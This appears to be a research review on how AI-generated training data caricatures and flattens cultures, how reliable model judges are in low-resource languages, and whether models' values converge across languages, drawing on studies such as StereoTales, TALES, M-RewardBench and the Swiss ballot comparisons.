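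1. They trained a classifier to separate a persona's comments from those of the unspecified "person". If it did no better than chance, there was no caricature.
2. They placed the comments on a scale from 0 to 1. Comments by the unspecified person on the topic score 0, and comments by the persona with no topic given score 1.

Suppose the raw measurements for a nonbinary persona are 0.1 at the topic end, 0.5 at the persona end and 0.4 for its comments on health. The score is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the comments are mostly about being nonbinary rather than about health.

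The classifier could distinguish every persona. Exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad topics such as health. It was lower for specific topics, such as overcoming a fear of driving. But a low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The comments by "a woman" scored low, yet when GPT-4 could choose the topic, it had her praise a new vacuum cleaner.

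CoMPosT compares GPT-4 only with itself, so it can't show how real nonbinary people would write about health. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models with people, using 3,200 participants in the United States. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered as members of 16 groups. The researchers used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'.

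The models' answers about what life in America is like for a group were significantly closer to the imitators' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The highest count, 23 of 24, was for white people, perhaps because they seldom mention their own race in writing. When the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, the groups' answers differed little and the effect disappeared.

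Flattening was more widespread, with nearly every model giving less varied answers than people did for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. The study covers groups within one country, so its results may not apply to national cultures.

In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for marking across 110 countries and regions. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 100 times for each country and each of eight topics. They counted a completion as marked if it contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name, or if it explained something in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)".

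Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. Explanations in brackets were rarest for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4's and Mistral's answers overlapped most with their answers for Western Europe, the Nordic countries and the English-speaking world.

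All the prompts were in English, and an English reader may welcome an explanation of what harira is. In training data for Algerians, though, the same explanation would teach a model to address them as foreigners.

### What newer tests find

Recent models do almost perfectly on multiple-choice tests of bias, but they still produce stereotypes when they write freely. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the team recorded the traits the model added. They kept pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as expected. For example, a pair would count if 5 percent of all characters worked in finance but 15 percent of Jewish characters did, a ratio of 3.

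A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated how harmful the pairs were. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance, and ten linked high income to being Jewish. Larger and stronger models did no better. About half of a model's harmful pairs appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so an English test would miss many of them. The British panel may also have missed insults that only Hindi or Arabic speakers would recognize.

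Members of a culture can find subtler faults. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India each read five stories set in their own area. Six models wrote the 540 stories, and the readers marked 88 percent of them as containing at least one misrepresentation. In an earlier round, one reader objected that not all South Indian households drink filter coffee and that many prefer tea. Another noted that a story set in Kolkata called the wedding floor art *rangoli*, the general Indian term, instead of the Bengali *alpana*.

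| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Cultural items misrepresented (%) | How relatable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 11.4 | 2.7 |

Cohere's multilingual Aya model did worst on all three measures. The 88 percent figure overstates how common caricature is, because it includes grammar mistakes and lapses in logic, and language errors were the most common problem in the Indian languages. Each story had only one reader, so the study can't show how often members of a culture would agree with each other.

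Bhagat and colleagues then turned the misrepresentations into factual questions. The models answered 76.9 percent correctly in English and 59.8 percent in Indian languages. They could often answer correctly about details they had gotten wrong in stories, so adding facts to the training data may not be enough to prevent these errors.

Generated stories for different countries may also differ only on the surface. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories in English for 193 nationalities on 125 topics. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, were not the newest. A classifier identified the intended nationality almost perfectly, but did no better than chance after the team removed the words most closely tied to each country, which made up 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary, depending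 on the model. The remaining text consisted of shared phrases such as "loved to play", which had been followed by baseball for an American child and cricket for an Indian one.

The team concludes that models insert local words into a common template, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In GPT-4o mini's stories for different countries, the overlap in four-word sequences was only 1.6 percent, and rose to 2.1 percent after the team removed the local words. Two stories can also have the same plot without sharing any phrases, so counting shared phrases is a poor way to compare plots.

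Bhatt and colleagues also report that the stereotyped words were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, though several of the scores seem to be three raters' average for a single word. For GPT-4o mini, however, fewer than 2 percent of any country's distinctive words matched a known stereotype.

### How caricature enters training data

A caricature in training data can become the model's normal answer to people who never mentioned their nationality, whereas a caricature in a chat affects one user, who has usually asked for a particular nationality.

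Some developers deliberately include stereotypes as cues. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) turns a written description of a culture into a small adapter for a language model. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the descriptions from samples of Reddit posts, and the team added commands such as "Write like a German". The team reports that the resulting text reflects both the commands and "stereotypical cultural traits".

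The training answers themselves came from people, on forums such as r/AskAGerman, which limits the caricature. But the team did not filter the answers for harmful content, and such forums attract questions about what outsiders find odd. Zhyper raised the base model's score on CulturalBench's multiple-choice questions from 55.9 to 68.8 percent. That test covers knowledge of customs, so a model could improve on it and still write like a stereotypical German.

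Other datasets flatten cultural differences by treating a large region as one culture. Keleg (2025) argues in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* that developers of Arabic models often do this, although more than 420 million people speak Arabic as their native language. For example, an answer in CIDAR, an instruction dataset that Arabic speakers had edited by hand, recommends that men wear a jellabiya and ghutra (a robe and headscarf) to a family gathering. These clothes suit some Gulf countries but not the whole Arab world.

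Keleg also criticizes a test of Arab values with more than 8,000 true-or-false statements, all generated by a GPT model. The test labels as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arab culture. Men and women do sit together in Beirut's cafés, but a model that called the statement true would lose a point. The developers of AceGPT and ALLaM both used this test.

Keleg picked these examples by hand and doesn't estimate how common such errors are. But the CIDAR case shows that human editing doesn't solve the problem if editors from one country write for all the others. The CultureLLM data similarly use Jordan and Iraq to represent Arabic culture.

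Persona sets can also misrepresent real populations. In the set described in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), 8.65 percent of the personas are from Poland, 3.34 percent from India and 0.23 percent from China. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), GPT-4o generated personas from answers to personality tests alone, and 29 percent of them were nonbinary, far above the share in any national population.

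### What reduces it

Census-based personas fix this kind of error directly, but it is less clear whether they also make the writing more varied. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who gave models short descriptions of random people, with details such as owning a cat named George, instead of a demographic label. In three of the four models, these descriptions produced the widest range of answers. Part of the increase came from answers that repeated the details, and the researchers did not check whether the range matched that of real people.

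Real documents give a model something to write about besides the group's name. CoMPosT found that specific topics reduce exaggeration, which suggests that using real documents should help. However, C-Mining deliberately selects topics that appear in only one language's Wikipedia, so its data may overstate how different cultures are. *From Surveys to Narratives* counts it as progress when a model's versions of different cultures become more distinct, but caricature also makes them more distinct, so this measure can hide the problem. Chitale and colleagues did not measure caricature in Updesh.

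Sampling for variety has helped little. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes less probable words more common. At 1.4 the model wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures. The wording of the instructions seems to matter more. In *StereoTales*, telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful pairs, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

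Review by members of the culture is the best-supported way to find faults, since an outsider would miss most of those reported in *TALES*. It is also affordable for small datasets. The readers earned 1,000 rupees for two hours, or about 200 rupees a story, so checking 10,000 stories would cost around 2 million rupees. But *TALES* did not train a model on the corrected stories, so the benefit for the finished model is unknown.

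### Whether the fault survives training

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B generate deliberately biased examples, mixed these with real survey answers, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Biased examples made up 0 to 50 percent of the mixture. At 20 percent or more, the model used more negative adjectives in stories about Arabic culture. It used fewer in stories about Spanish culture at every percentage.

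So bias in the data can affect the trained model, but not in a predictable direction. In a parallel test on gender, biased data widened the gap between the salaries Llama recommended for men and women, but shifted GPT-4o mini in favour of women. Repeating the process over several rounds made Llama's gender bias worse. The team did not test repeated rounds on culture. Counting negative adjectives would also miss flattering stereotypes.

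A better test would train three copies of one model on equal numbers of examples about the same topics in, for example, Moroccan Arabic. The first would learn from text that a model wrote when told only to write as a Moroccan, the second from text based on census personas and local documents, and the third from text by Moroccans of different ages and regions. A fourth copy would get no cultural examples. The researchers would then ask all four about topics missing from the training data, without mentioning Morocco, because most Moroccans would not mention it when using the model.

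Moroccans would answer the same questions, and people from elsewhere would imitate them. If the copy trained on label-only text answered more like the imitators than the untrained copy did, or gave a narrower range of answers, the caricature would have carried over into the trained copy. Training more copies on data containing 5, 20 and 50 percent label-only text would show how much a developer can safely use.

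## Whether anyone can check data in languages where models are weak

Native speakers caught most of the softened insults and misplaced customs described so far. But no developer can pay speakers to read millions of examples in 70 languages, so most rely on simple programs and model judges. In a language such as Assamese or Wolof, the best available judge is often the same kind of model that wrote the bad text. If a model learned Assamese from pages that also contained Bengali, it may put Bengali words into its Assamese and then accept them when it scores the text.

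### What a weak judge does to a dataset

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 examples in Wolof, and 200 are bad. The judge misses half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. It keeps 100 bad examples and 720 good ones, so the share of bad examples falls from 20 to about 12 percent. Of the 180 examples it discards, 80 are good.

A second judge with the same error rates would lower the bad share to about 7 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the second round would change nothing. Two models that learned Wolof from the same few web pages may make mostly the same mistakes.

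The effect of the same judge also depends on how many bad examples there are to begin with.

| Bad examples before filtering (%) | Bad examples after filtering (%) | Good examples among those discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 44 |
| 50 | 35.7 | 17 |

Nearly everything the judge discards is good when the data are already clean, and if half of the data are bad, more than a third of what it keeps is still bad.

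A judge is unlikely to reject good examples at random. Suppose that 100 of the 800 good Wolof examples are colloquial, and that 50 of the 80 wrongly rejected examples are among them. The colloquial share of the good examples then drops from 12.5 to 6.9 percent. The filtered dataset has fewer errors, but a model trained on it learns a more formal Wolof than people speak.

### What each check can detect

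Updesh, the Indian dataset with 9.5 million examples, went through the usual checks. Chitale and colleagues first discarded any example that a language-identification program didn't assign to the right language with at least 75 percent confidence. A second program discarded examples that repeated too many words.

Together, the two filters removed less than 2 percent of most parts of the dataset, but they removed 17 percent of the translations from English into Indian languages. Assamese lost the most, because the model often wrote Bengali instead. The filters also removed nearly 4 percent of a set of worked examples, largely because of repetition in the Urdu text.

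Language identification is good at catching this kind of failure, but it would pass an Assamese text that is false, rude or stilted. It can also reject real speech that mixes languages. A repetition filter catches little besides text from a model stuck in a loop. The low drop rates are therefore evidence that the text was varied and in the right language, but not that it was good.

To check the translated part of Updesh, the team had a model translate 4,096 examples per language and task back into English, then scored the overlap with the originals from 0 to 100. The scores range from 43 for Odia reading comprehension to 97 for Assamese worked examples, though the team describes them as consistently high. On the worked examples, Assamese and Odia both scored higher than Hindi, which has far more text for models to learn from. This may be because the translations left some text in English,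 which would come back unchanged. Back-translation can't distinguish untranslated text from an excellent translation, and it can also miss the loss of tone that Tamil speakers noticed in translated insults.

Quality estimation needs both a source text and its translation, so it can't score the roughly 1.7 million Updesh examples, most of them in Indian languages, that a model wrote without translating. Its predictions are also less reliable in languages where few people have rated translations.

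The team had GPT-4o rate 2,000 of the generated examples, using the same instructions it gave native speakers. GPT-4o and the speakers agreed 96 to 98 percent of the time on toxicity, but only 45 to 60 percent of the time on fluency and on whether a character in a dialogue stayed consistent.

The toxicity figure is less impressive than it looks because the team started from harmless topics and expected few toxic examples. Speakers checked 500 examples and flagged only one for problematic content, so a program that labeled every example clean would have agreed with them 99.8 percent of the time.

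The fluency figure is also hard to interpret. The speakers gave almost every example the top mark, so most of the disagreements are probably examples that GPT-4o marked lower. Either GPT-4o was too strict or the speakers were too generous. If the speakers were right, filtering by GPT-4o's fluency scores would discard a lot of fluent text.

Native review can detect all these faults, but only in the examples that people read. If 1 percent of the examples in a dataset have a serious fault, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37 percent of the time. The Updesh team reviewed 400 examples in each of five languages and none in the other eight Indian languages, including Odia, which had the lowest average score in the back-translation check.

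### How judges did in multilingual tests

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can pick the better of two answers. They translated about 2,870 English preference pairs into 23 fairly well-resourced languages, mostly with Google Translate, and ran 25 models on them. Guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | How it judges | Average (%) | Best language (%) | Worst language (%) |
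|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Follows an instruction to choose | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Follows an instruction to choose | 71.9 | Ukrainian, 73.9 | Korean, 67.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Probabilities learned with DPO | 68.1 | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 |

Models instructed to choose the better answer scored on average about 3 points lower in other languages than in English. Reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8 points. This is a problem for methods such as Cohere's, in which a reward model picks the training answers in every language. The ten best models lost the least on reasoning, about 2 points, and lost close to 6 points on conversation and safety.

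Translation causes some of the loss, since a better translation system raised scores by 1 to 3 points. The test provides no evidence about Assamese or Wolof, because all the languages it covers have more resources.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tests whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Five models judged reference answers for five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. Because every answer was supposed to be correct, the test measures how often a judge rejects good answers, not how often it accepts bad ones. GPT-4o rejected 8 percent of the correct answers about short passages, 15 percent of the correct maths answers and 34 percent of the reference summaries, some of which may have been poor.

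They measured consistency with kappa, which is 0 when verdicts match only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always match. They report an average of about 0.3, though the figures in their main results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was lowest in low-resource languages. On maths answers in Telugu, one judge's verdicts matched its English verdicts hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.002). Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

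These numbers make the judges look worse than they are, because kappa can be low even when most verdicts match, if nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of the answers in each of two languages, and its verdicts match on 93 percent of them. They would match on 90.5 percent by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is 2.5 / 9.5, or 0.26. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 on the short passages, although it accepted nearly 98 percent of the correct answers. A test that included wrong answers would measure the judges more fairly.

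*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores that people and models gave the same outputs under the same instructions, for the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The comparison covered open questions in 10 languages and summaries in 14, both scored from 1 to 7, and translation in 16. The organizers considered a model a good judge if its scores rose and fell with the human ones. No outside team entered a valid system, so the organizers tested popular models themselves. They concluded that unreliable evaluation remains a problem.

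Salamanca and colleagues say the WMT results support their choice of GPT-4.1 as the best and strictest judge for Tiny Aya. But WMT did not cover Wolof, and the best available judge could still be poor in that language.

Few developers run such comparisons. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 33 used a judge in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and just one of those combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey also found a tendency to overtrust the scores. Most of the judges in all these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and today's strongest models are probably better, at least in languages with plenty of text.

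### Lessons from machine translation

Translation researchers have tested their scoring methods against human ratings every year since 2007. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of multilingual models should adopt translation researchers' practices.

No scoring method is best for every language. Kreutzer and colleagues took 200 comparisons in each of 18 languages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies, and had four models judge them. Agreement with the voters was between 0.20 and 0.28 on a scale similar to kappa. GPT-4o and Command A were each the best judge in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse in one.

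Another option is to write test prompts in the target language. When the team translated 250 prompts into another language and back, Aya Expanse's lead over Gemma 2 grew by an average of 2 to 14 points, depending on the translation system. The team suspects that Aya Expanse handles translated prompts better because it was trained on so many.

Developers should also check that their samples are large enough. In Hebrew, GPT-4o rated Aya Expanse above a Qwen model by such a wide margin that a few prompts were enough to show the difference, but in Chinese 300 prompts were not enough to establish one. Most multilingual tests of open-ended writing have fewer than 500 prompts per language. A developer who compares two equally good models in 70 languages should also expect three or four false differences at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

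### Why Tiny Aya dropped win rates

Developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers their model's answer to a rival's. Early in its development, Tiny Aya won more than 90 percent of its comparisons with Gemma 3 in Welsh. It won because it answered in Welsh, regardless of how good the Welsh was. The result raised the average win rate across languages but did not show whether the model's Welsh was nearly as good as its English.

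Salamanca and colleagues replaced win rates with a rubric. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, following instructions, coherence and fluency, and explains each score before giving it. A program then averages the four scores and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a fluent Welsh answer with wrong facts might score 2 for accuracy, 5 for following instructions, 6 for coherence and 7 for fluency. The average is 5, which converts to 0.67. A developer can tell from the separate scores that the facts are the problem.

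A rubric makes scores easier to compare across languages, but it doesn't improve the judge's Welsh. If GPT-4.1 can't distinguish good Welsh from clumsy Welsh, its fluency scores will be more consistent but still wrong. The team also measured separately how often models answered in the wrong language, which a simple program can detect without a judge.

### When speakers disagree

Model judges are evaluated against native speakers, who don't always agree with each other. In *The Culture Funnel*, annotators often disagreed about whether a text had cultural content, and the safety experts who checked MSafeTemp's prompts disputed roughly a third of the "harmless" labels. Chatbot Arena users called between 27 and 43 percent of comparisons a tie, depending on the language.

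Some disagreements are about values. Gureja and colleagues asked speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated answers, and the speakers' choices initially matched the English labels 80 to 87 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches came from safety examples, where speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels. After this and a round of filtering, agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent. Updating the labels this way makes sense for a test of whether models recognize refusals, but it would be a mistake in a study of what Indonesians want a model to refuse.

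A judge can't be expected to agree with speakers more often than the speakers agree with each other. If two Assamese speakers give the same fluency score 65 percent of the time, a judge that matches each of them 60 percent of the time is nearly as good as a third speaker. Updesh's 45 to 60 percent agreement would be easier to interpret if the paper also reported how often its speakers agreed with one another.

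### A check that a small team can afford

A few hundred ratings from native speakers are enough to estimate a judge's errors. In the Wolof example, the judge kept 820 examples and rejected 180. Speakers could read 150 from each group without knowing which group an example came from. Suppose they find 18 bad examples among the kept ones (12 percent) and 84 among the rejected ones (56 percent). Applied to the full groups, those rates give an estimated 98 bad examples among the 820 kept and 101 among the 180 rejected, so the judge missed about half of the bad examples. With a sample of 150, the 12 percent could be off by about 5 points in either direction, but that is accurate enough to show that this judge misses too many.

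The Updesh team paid $2 per example, which it describes as well above the usual rate. At that price, having two speakers read 300 examples each would cost $1,200 per language, or $84,000 for all 70 of Tiny Aya's languages. These figures exclude the cost of finding speakers, which for Wolof may be harder than paying them.

Using judge models from several companies can reduce the number of examples that speakers need to read. The developer runs three judges on every example and sends speakers the ones on which the judges disagree. If the judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 examples, having a speaker read each of those once costs $2,000. The speakers should also read a random sample of the rest, because judges with the same blind spot will miss the same bad examples.

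When Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open models used as judges, the vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best in only two. Voting helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but a small set of ratings by native speakers could identify that judge. Combining one judge's verdicts across several languages is not a substitute for using several judges. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), doing so raised accuracy by about a point on four datasets and lowered it by 10 to 17 points on two others.

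Publishing the ratings costs almost nothing. Companies replace their models often, so a study of how well GPT-4o judges Assamese soon loses its value, but researchers can use the Assamese ratings to test every later judge. WMT released its 2025 outputs and human scores for this purpose. WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) no longer includes a contest for judges, but it plans to use human raters for part of the evaluation, and its 24 test languages include Yoruba and Haitian Creole, which the 2025 judging contest left out. If the organizers release those ratings, anyone can use them to test judges in these two languages.

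### When to trust a judge in a language

A developer could trust a judge's fluency scores in Assamese if the judge agreed with speakers about as often as speakers agreed with each other, on bad examples as well as good ones. The judge should also do clearly better than a program that always gives the most common score. GPT-4o's toxicity ratings on Updesh would probably fail that test.

A random sample may contain too few bad examples to test whether a model can judge the data, so speakers can create some. They might take 100 good Assamese texts and add an error to each, such as a Bengali phrase, the wrong level of politeness or a false detail about a festival. A judge that catches 90 of the 100 probably catches between about 83 and 95 percent of such errors. The developer would also need to test the judge on the unaltered texts, since a judge that rejects everything would catch all 100 errors.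 Speakers tend to invent errors that they find obvious, so the test should also include real mistakes from the model that wrote the data. It should include mistakes from other companies' models too, in case the judge misses more errors from models in its own family.

A judge that passes the test on fluency may still be unreliable on insults or customs, and any new version would have to be tested again.

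Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a judge's high score on their test leads to a better multilingual model. A developer could find out by training three copies of a small model on equal amounts of Assamese text: one on text the judge selected, one on text Assamese speakers selected, and one on text selected at random. Assamese speakers would compare the copies' answers without knowing which was which. If the copy trained on the judge's selection did no better than the one trained on the random selection, the developer could drop the judge and pay speakers instead.

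## Whether models' values are converging, and whose norms should count

Even a model judge with perfect Assamese would have to choose between two well-written answers about marriage, and it would apply the same preferences in every language. If developers everywhere rely on the same few models to write and grade their data, those preferences could spread to their models too.

### How a few teachers could spread one outlook

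Suppose a developer uses the same procedure to create training data in 70 languages. It asks three teacher models whether a newly married couple should live with the husband's parents, and each independently recommends a separate home 70 percent of the time. If the developer kept one answer at random, 70 percent of the training answers would give that advice. If a judge picks that advice whenever at least one teacher offers it, the share rises to 97 percent (1 − 0.3³).

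Real pipelines look similar. Tiny Aya's answers came from three teachers, one of which also wrote the combined versions. Sahu and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a popular preference set, as users' prompts with ratings from a model. Judges can also be more accurate in some languages than in others. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values differed by 26 points between its best and worst languages, though detailed instructions improved most models' accuracy somewhat.

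Worries about convergence combine three claims: that different models have similar values, that a single model gives similar answers in every language, and that people who use models become more alike. Each could be true without the others. For example, models could agree with each other in English but change their answers in Hindi, and people could read the same advice every day without following it.

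### Whether different models resemble each other

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended English prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They converted the answers into embeddings and scored the similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2.

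A single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto word for word, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic and vocabulary. They used Jiang and colleagues' data to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent above 0.8, even with a setting meant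 to increase variety. So the models repeat ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the supposedly human submissions came from language models.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar values, because two answers about living with parents could share most of their phrases and still give opposite advice.

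### What people prefer and what models offer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) directly compares the values of models and people. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose one of four answers to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer, and the other three varied along a dimension of values. For a message about a bereavement, for example, one of the three might offer the comfort of faith, another might say that healing takes time, and the third might balance the two.

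Most of the prompts tested the two axes of the World Values Survey map, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread over all four quadrants of the map. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, compared with only 41 percent of people's scores.

The 41 percent figure is for English. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. People chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote freely. Each person answered only about seven prompts per axis, so some of the spread between people is chance, but chance can't explain why the models so rarely gave a traditional answer.

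This matters for alignment data because annotators can only choose among the answers they see. When four answers were sampled separately from one model, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time. If every answer has the same chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4 percent, and a developer would need about 23 answers for a 60 percent chance of getting a traditional one. Zhang and colleagues reached 60 percent with four answers by asking the model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

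To test what a model could learn from such sets, the team had GPT-4o stand in for annotators, choosing the answers that best matched a given value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary samples, the trained models beat the originals about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the varied samples, they won roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that the varied sets carry more information, but not how well a model would learn real people's tastes.

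The team then used the method to collect the Community Alignment Dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66 percent of the comparisons are not in English. A model still writes the candidate answers, so a "traditional" answer may be a caricature of what a religious Brazilian would say.

### Whether one model answers alike in every language

Switzerland is a good test case because its citizens vote on the same questions in several languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The table shows how often each model voted yes in each language, and how often it gave the same answer in all four, leaving out refusals.

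| Model | Yes, German (%) | Yes, French (%) | Yes, Italian (%) | Yes, Romansh (%) | Same answer in all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 97.9 |
| Claude | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 93.8 |
| Qwen | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83.3 |
| Grok | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81.2 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77.1 |
| Llama | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58.3 |
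| Mistral | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50.0 |

A model that chose yes or no by coin flip in each of the four languages would give the same answer in all four on only one vote in eight, so GPT-5.4 and Claude are consistent. Grok's figure is weaker evidence of consistency because it voted no about nine times in ten, and a model that did so at random would give four matching answers about 60 percent of the time. Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so its 82 percent is based on about 28 answers. Only Llama's and Mistral's answers differed significantly between languages.

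Commercial models were also consistent in other tests. In Agarwal and Choudhury's *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured honesty over autonomy in English, Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), American and Chinese models had similar value profiles, and changing the questionnaire's language barely altered them (correlations between 0.954 and 0.991). A correlation can miss some changes, such as a model raising all its scores equally in one language.

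Smaller and older models vary more, but the variation does not always bring them closer to local opinion. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in six languages with dilemmas about 12 officially promoted Chinese values, such as harmony and patriotism. The two Qwen models were fairly steady across languages. A small Mistral model supported these values least in Chinese, scoring 63.6, compared with 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. The dilemmas set each value against an alternative such as personal gain, so high scores may partly reflect a tendency to choose the respectable option.

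A model that adapted to Chinese speakers would show the opposite pattern, so Mistral's drop more likely reflects its weak Chinese. Zahraei and colleagues also found that asking questions in Arabic, Persian or Turkish moved models further from local opinion. But Libovický found that using a country's own language could improve the match, most clearly for EuroLLM, a model for European languages, and less for Qwen.

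Translation errors don't seem to explain all the differences between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' scores on a political questionnaire shifted between English, Spanish and French. The broad pattern remained when machine translations replaced the official ones, though individual models' scores did depend on the translation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the role, topic, language or randomness setting could move a model's value score by more than 20 percent of the scale, while the ranking of the models remained stable. One model's score in one language is therefore weak evidence of its values.

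### Whether people who use models become more alike

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how AI suggestions affect people's writing, with 60 participants from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. A randomly chosen group in each country got inline suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

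On a measure like the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the email, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so the change went beyond the choice of foods and festivals. Suggestions moved Indians toward the Americans' unaided style more than they moved Americans toward the Indians', but both effects were small.

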